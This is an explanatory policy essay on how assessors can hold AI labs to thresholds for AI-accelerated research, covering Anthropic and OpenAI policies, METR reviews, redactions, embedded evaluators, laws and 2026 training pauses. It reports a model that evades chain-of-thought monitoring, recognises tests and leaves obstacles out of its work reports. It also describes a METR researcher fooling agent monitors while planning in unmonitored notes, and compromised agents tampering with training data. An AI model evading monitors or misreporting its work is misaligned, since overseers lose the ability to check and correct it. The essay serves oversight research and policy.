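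The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the US. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a serious danger from AI, even if the company had broken no other law. Anthropic's draft federal bill could weaken protections for whistleblowers. By Wiblin's account, it would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. SB 53 protects people who report violations of such requirements, so removing the requirements would leave fewer violations to report, even if the whistleblower sections survived.

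These laws can't help if nobody sees the wrongdoing. Suppose each witness independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. With 1,000 witnesses, a report is almost certain. With 100, the chance is 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and with ten it is under 10%. Each of the ten would have to be almost ten times as likely to report it to match the chance with 100.

But people in a small group have more reason to stay silent, because anonymity protects them less. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies can check how often each employee opened a leaked document. Someone who complained internally before a leak is also an obvious suspect. If only four people knew about a plan, a manager may be able to guess who reported it without any records.

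## Deciding what to require of a lab

A lab will more readily accept a limit before it has to give anything up to comply. An assessor should ask the lab to set a threshold in advance, measure itself against it, let outsiders check the measurement, publish the result, and act when it crosses the threshold. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had reached a threshold for automated research. They have explained much less about what will change as a result.

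### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes the threshold and what Anthropic plans to have done by the time it reaches that point. The table takes OpenAI's levels from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Definition | What it triggers |
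|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Security against the best-resourced hackers; monitoring of everything in the company's own AI development |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or several months of major improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

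Anthropic's threshold is twice the old pace and OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times, so a lab could be well past Anthropic's threshold while still far short of OpenAI's. If METR's estimate of 1.9 times is right, Anthropic would have to speed up by a further factor of 2.6 to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, though the two companies measure from different starting points.

Anthropic doesn't have to stop if it crosses the threshold in its safety policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had rewritten the policy, dropping its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

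These thresholds mostly trigger protection against theft and misbehaving models. They don't require a lab to give outsiders better access or to preserve its researchers' influence. Tighter security could reduce both, because fewer people could use or examine the strongest models.

### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller model launched the same day, does not meet it (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

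OpenAI describes Astra as the first model at this level that it has deployed externally. An unreleased model may have reached the level earlier, and staff could have used it to help build Astra. An assessor should ask when any internal model first reached the level, because the public release could have come months later.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its internal security and monitoring. But it found in tests that the new Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some cases, shows more signs of recognising tests, and more often leaves known obstacles out of reports on its work. Security against theft doesn't address these problems. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's measures would be enough when it mattered most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage. A lab should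 have to show that its monitoring works on the model that crossed the threshold, because results from an older model may no longer apply.

### How Anthropic reached its line

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would lead to a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic planned some revisions, but METR reached the same judgement in an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

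One small fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a survey question as a "no". A more serious one was that it had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR went on to measure this at the company in the autumn.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The rating seems to have been right, but an assessor should be wary of a correct rating with weak support, because the lab may not notice when it stops being correct.

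The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before. ai.rud.is explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. The company estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

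The estimates then rose quickly. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the later Haiku 5.5 card, and METR estimated 1.9 times in November. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's analysis of Anthropic's private figures gave 1.97 times.

80,000 Hours also reports that in the latest filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic says it has crossed its line, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. That isn't much of an answer, since it had planned to have the security and monitoring in place by then. An assessor should ask for proof that both work now.

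On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said in a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy and new safety and security measures. The analysis would be most useful if it listed the measures that were due at the threshold, the date Anthropic completed each one, and who checked it.

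### Writing a threshold that people can test

The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the comparison. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace, when factors other than AI also differed.

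These comparisons can give different results. METR's guess about AI's contribution implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Its actual pace is 1.9 times the old one, which is about 1.6 times what it would be without AI (1.9/1.2). A lab could honestly report either 1.9 or 1.6, so the threshold has to specify which comparison counts, the reference period, and the tasks or index used to measure progress.

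A threshold of 2 is also too precise for the available measurements. As a rough illustration, suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.9 and about as wide as METR's confidence interval (1.5 to 2.8). The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then a little under 40%. A lab that waits until its best estimate reaches 2 therefore runs a substantial risk of having already passed the threshold.

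It would be better to base the requirement on a probability. For example, a lab could have to complete its safeguards once there is a 20% chance that it has passed 2. There could also be an early warning at 1.5. On the same assumptions, there was more than a 90% chance that Anthropic had passed that level. The early warning would give staff time to build the safeguards, which would justify some false alarms.

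Reports also need to keep up with the research. Anthropic published its risk reports six months apart. In that time, its models would gain 7.5 points on its capabilities index at the old pace and 14.5 at the recent pace. The August report covered the period to mid-July, before the company had finished training Models 3 and 4. A rule could instead require a lab to update its assessment whenever a new model starts helping with research or after every five points of progress, whichever comes first.

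### METR's access and the redactions

A lab that measures itself has an interest in the result, especially just before it sells shares. METR's autumn assessment shows how much access an outside assessor can get. Besides benchmark scores and interviews, Anthropic gave METR internal data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for future models.

In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without these terms, which uncutnews.ch reproduced, a reader couldn't tell a complete account from one missing its main evidence. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing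 what they covered.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR is worried about.

This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold every summary number, since a competitor would learn little from knowing, for example, that half of the evidence concerned one stage of training. Anthropic also has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which decided any particular case.

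Readers lose a lot by not seeing the redacted evidence, more than they would if everyone had agreed on how to read it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Someone who prefers Toby Ord's estimate of 1.4 can't check whether the hidden evidence rules it out, and has to rely on METR's judgement.

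Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This risk was probably easier to assess in public because evidence about whether agents could escape control is less useful to a competitor than evidence about what makes research faster.

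An assessor can reduce the drawbacks of redaction by asking a second evaluator or a government institute to read the unredacted evidence and say whether they agree with the assessor's conclusion. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the lab justifies them again, since a training secret loses value as competitors catch up.

Ideally, the evaluator wouldn't depend on the lab for future access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access and tokens. METR criticised Anthropic publicly in May and still got deep access in August, which is evidence of its independence. But Anthropic could have refused that access, and a less confident evaluator might soften a finding to be invited back.

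### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a lab can notice things that don't appear in documents. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators as part of his call to slow development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

There is some evidence that embedding works. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but planned the attacks in notes that nobody monitored. METR concluded that current models would find such attacks very hard, because a model would probably also have to plan in writing, and monitors that read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost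 immediately.

Anthropic couldn't have learned this from a document about how its monitors were supposed to work. The result also shows how much depends on reading the agents' plans, and OpenAI's tests suggest reading them may be getting less reliable. Someone should repeat the exercise with each new model.

It is less clear what the September pledges have produced. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic repeated its commitment in the registration document for its share offering. But McCandlish says METR's autumn assessment began well before the pledge and is separate from it, so it doesn't count as fulfilling the pledge. OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact with METR only weeks after Altman's promise. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, outside evaluators need people inside a lab who feel safe talking to them.

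An assessor can test a lab's pledge to embed evaluators by asking a few factual questions. Who are the evaluators, and when did they start? Can they use the newest internal model and read its transcripts without asking first? Can they interview staff without a manager present? Can the lab dismiss the evaluators or block what they publish? If the lab can't answer these questions, it hasn't embedded evaluators.

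### Two sets of proposals

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues proposed four safeguards for labs where agents do or greatly accelerate much of the development. In the research organisation RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues looked for policies that would work whether progress turned out fast or slow, and found that labs don't systematically report several basic facts. The table shows which of the three feared effects each safeguard or unreported fact bears on.

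| Source | Safeguard or missing fact | Effect it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Staff understand the safety-critical details of how models are trained and tested | Alignment errors; researchers' influence |
| | Tools that detect agents seriously misusing compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs | Alignment errors |
| | Rapid warnings to the home government about catastrophic risks | Alignment errors |
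| | Security that stops people and AI systems from stealing critical software | Mostly theft; may narrow access |
| Sarma and colleagues | Share of research that AI does | All three, indirectly |
| | Compute given to experiments that AI directs | Researchers' influence |
| | How far improvements come from AI's own ideas | Researchers' influence |
| | Protection of research agents against tampering | Alignment errors |

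Research agents have the same access to a lab's code, data and models as a trusted employee. In the RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. For example, a small change to training data could reach later models by the same routes as an accidental flaw. Security that checks only for stolen files would miss this change, because the intruder wouldn't need to steal anything.

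The missing facts RAND identified are also easier to report than a randomized trial is to run. Steratore told Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. A lab could start by publishing rough figures and improve them later. OpenAI has published some early data, and according to Help Net Security, it wants the law to require all AI companies to disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

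Neither set of measures does much about economic inequality. That is reasonable for a lab safety policy, since a lab can't set taxes, but a lab does control who gets its models. An assessor could require the lab to publish when staff first used each model and when outsiders got it, and to give outside safety researchers supervised access to the strongest version. The assessor could also protect researchers' influence by requiring the lab to let them raise concerns directly with its outside evaluators. None of these measures would require the lab to reveal how it trains its models.

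### What the law requires inside a lab

Many AI laws apply when a company puts a product on the market, but automated research can become dangerous before then.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send summaries of these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

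The law doesn't require anyone independent to check these assessments. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported in September 2025 that legislators had just removed mandatory third-party audits from the bill. Without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up, so the law's limited protection for whistleblowers matters more.

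New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, so it should cover internal use in much the same way, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties generally apply to models that the developer places on the EU market. The Act's introductory text excludes a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights. A lab might argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research. But if that model writes the training data for a commercial successor, a regulator could reasonably reply that it is essential to the product, so an assessor can't assume that European law covers an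 unreleased model.

The US government has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These would be useful requirements, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company can weaken its controls or ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

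Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki expects voluntary policies such as the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy may have to become widely mandated standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved. Until then, an assessor can get binding terms through a contract. A government or large company that buys a lab's services could make outside evaluation a condition of the purchase.

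### What the 2026 pauses stopped

Labs paused several kinds of work in 2026. OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI's announcement of a broader pause in September. Anthropic describes its first two pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and Amodei disclosed the third on 30 November.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long |
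|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks |
| | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
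| Anthropic, disclosed in November | Pre-training of its next model | Six weeks |

Stopping a training run doesn't necessarily stop research. While the run is paused, agents can keep writing code, testing ideas on small models and preparing data, and the lab may recover much of the lost time afterwards. OpenAI's September pause was different because it covered tool use, which agents need for research. A lab that wants to slow automated research has to restrict its agents as well as its training runs.

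The September pause doesn't seem to have delayed releases for long, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing the pause. Perhaps the company fixed the problem quickly, or perhaps most of the training was already complete. To judge whether the pause achieved anything, an assessor would need to know what safeguard OpenAI was waiting for, who confirmed that it worked, and whether agents kept working on exempt projects during the pause.

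### Does a lone pause hand the lead to others?

The usual objection is that if one lab pauses alone, its competitors will overtake it, and the most advanced AI will end up with a developer that may be less careful. Mowshowitz finds this reasoning in Anthropic's share-offering document. The company won't slow down alone. It tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, so its business plan depends on an ability that it also treats as a danger in its threshold.

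How long a leading lab can pause depends on its lead and its rival's pace:

longest pause before losing the lead = lead / rival's rate of progress

A lab with a five-point lead on a capabilities index could pause for four months before its closest rival caught up, if the rival improves by 15 points a year. If the rival improves by 29 points a year, the lab has about two months. It would still be ahead after a six-week pause in either case, because the rival would gain 1.7 or 3.3 points. So the objection is strong against a long pause but weak against a short one by a lab that is clearly ahead. A lab without a lead would lose ground from the first day of a pause, though its absence may also have less effect on the overall pace.

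A short pause looks affordable for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count and could keep selling its existing models while it waited. A long pause would be harder because the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. It could use some of that compute to serve customers or do alignment research, but investors would be paying for capacity they expected to produce better models.

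The objection also assumes that rivals would keep going. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Pachocki wants labs to improve their safeguards and coordinate slowdowns when they need time to build confidence in them. Each lab could promise to pause if the others do, but it would need a way to confirm that they had stopped. Embedded evaluators could confirm this if they could see how each lab was using its computers and report a breach.

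A court could also impose a limit on several labs at once. In November, EconoTimes reported that Californian nonprofits had sued companies belonging to five groups of AI developers. The nonprofits want the court to stop the development or deployment of more capable systems, and to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. An order like that would remove each defendant's fear of losing to the others, but not its fear of losing to a developer outside the court's reach.

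An assessor can reasonably require a lab to commit to short pauses on its own and longer ones if its main rivals also pause. The lab should write down in advance what triggers each pause, which training runs and agents it covers, and what evidence would justify restarting. Someone other than the managers responsible for the delayed model should decide whether the evidence is good enough, because those managers will be under the most pressure to restart.
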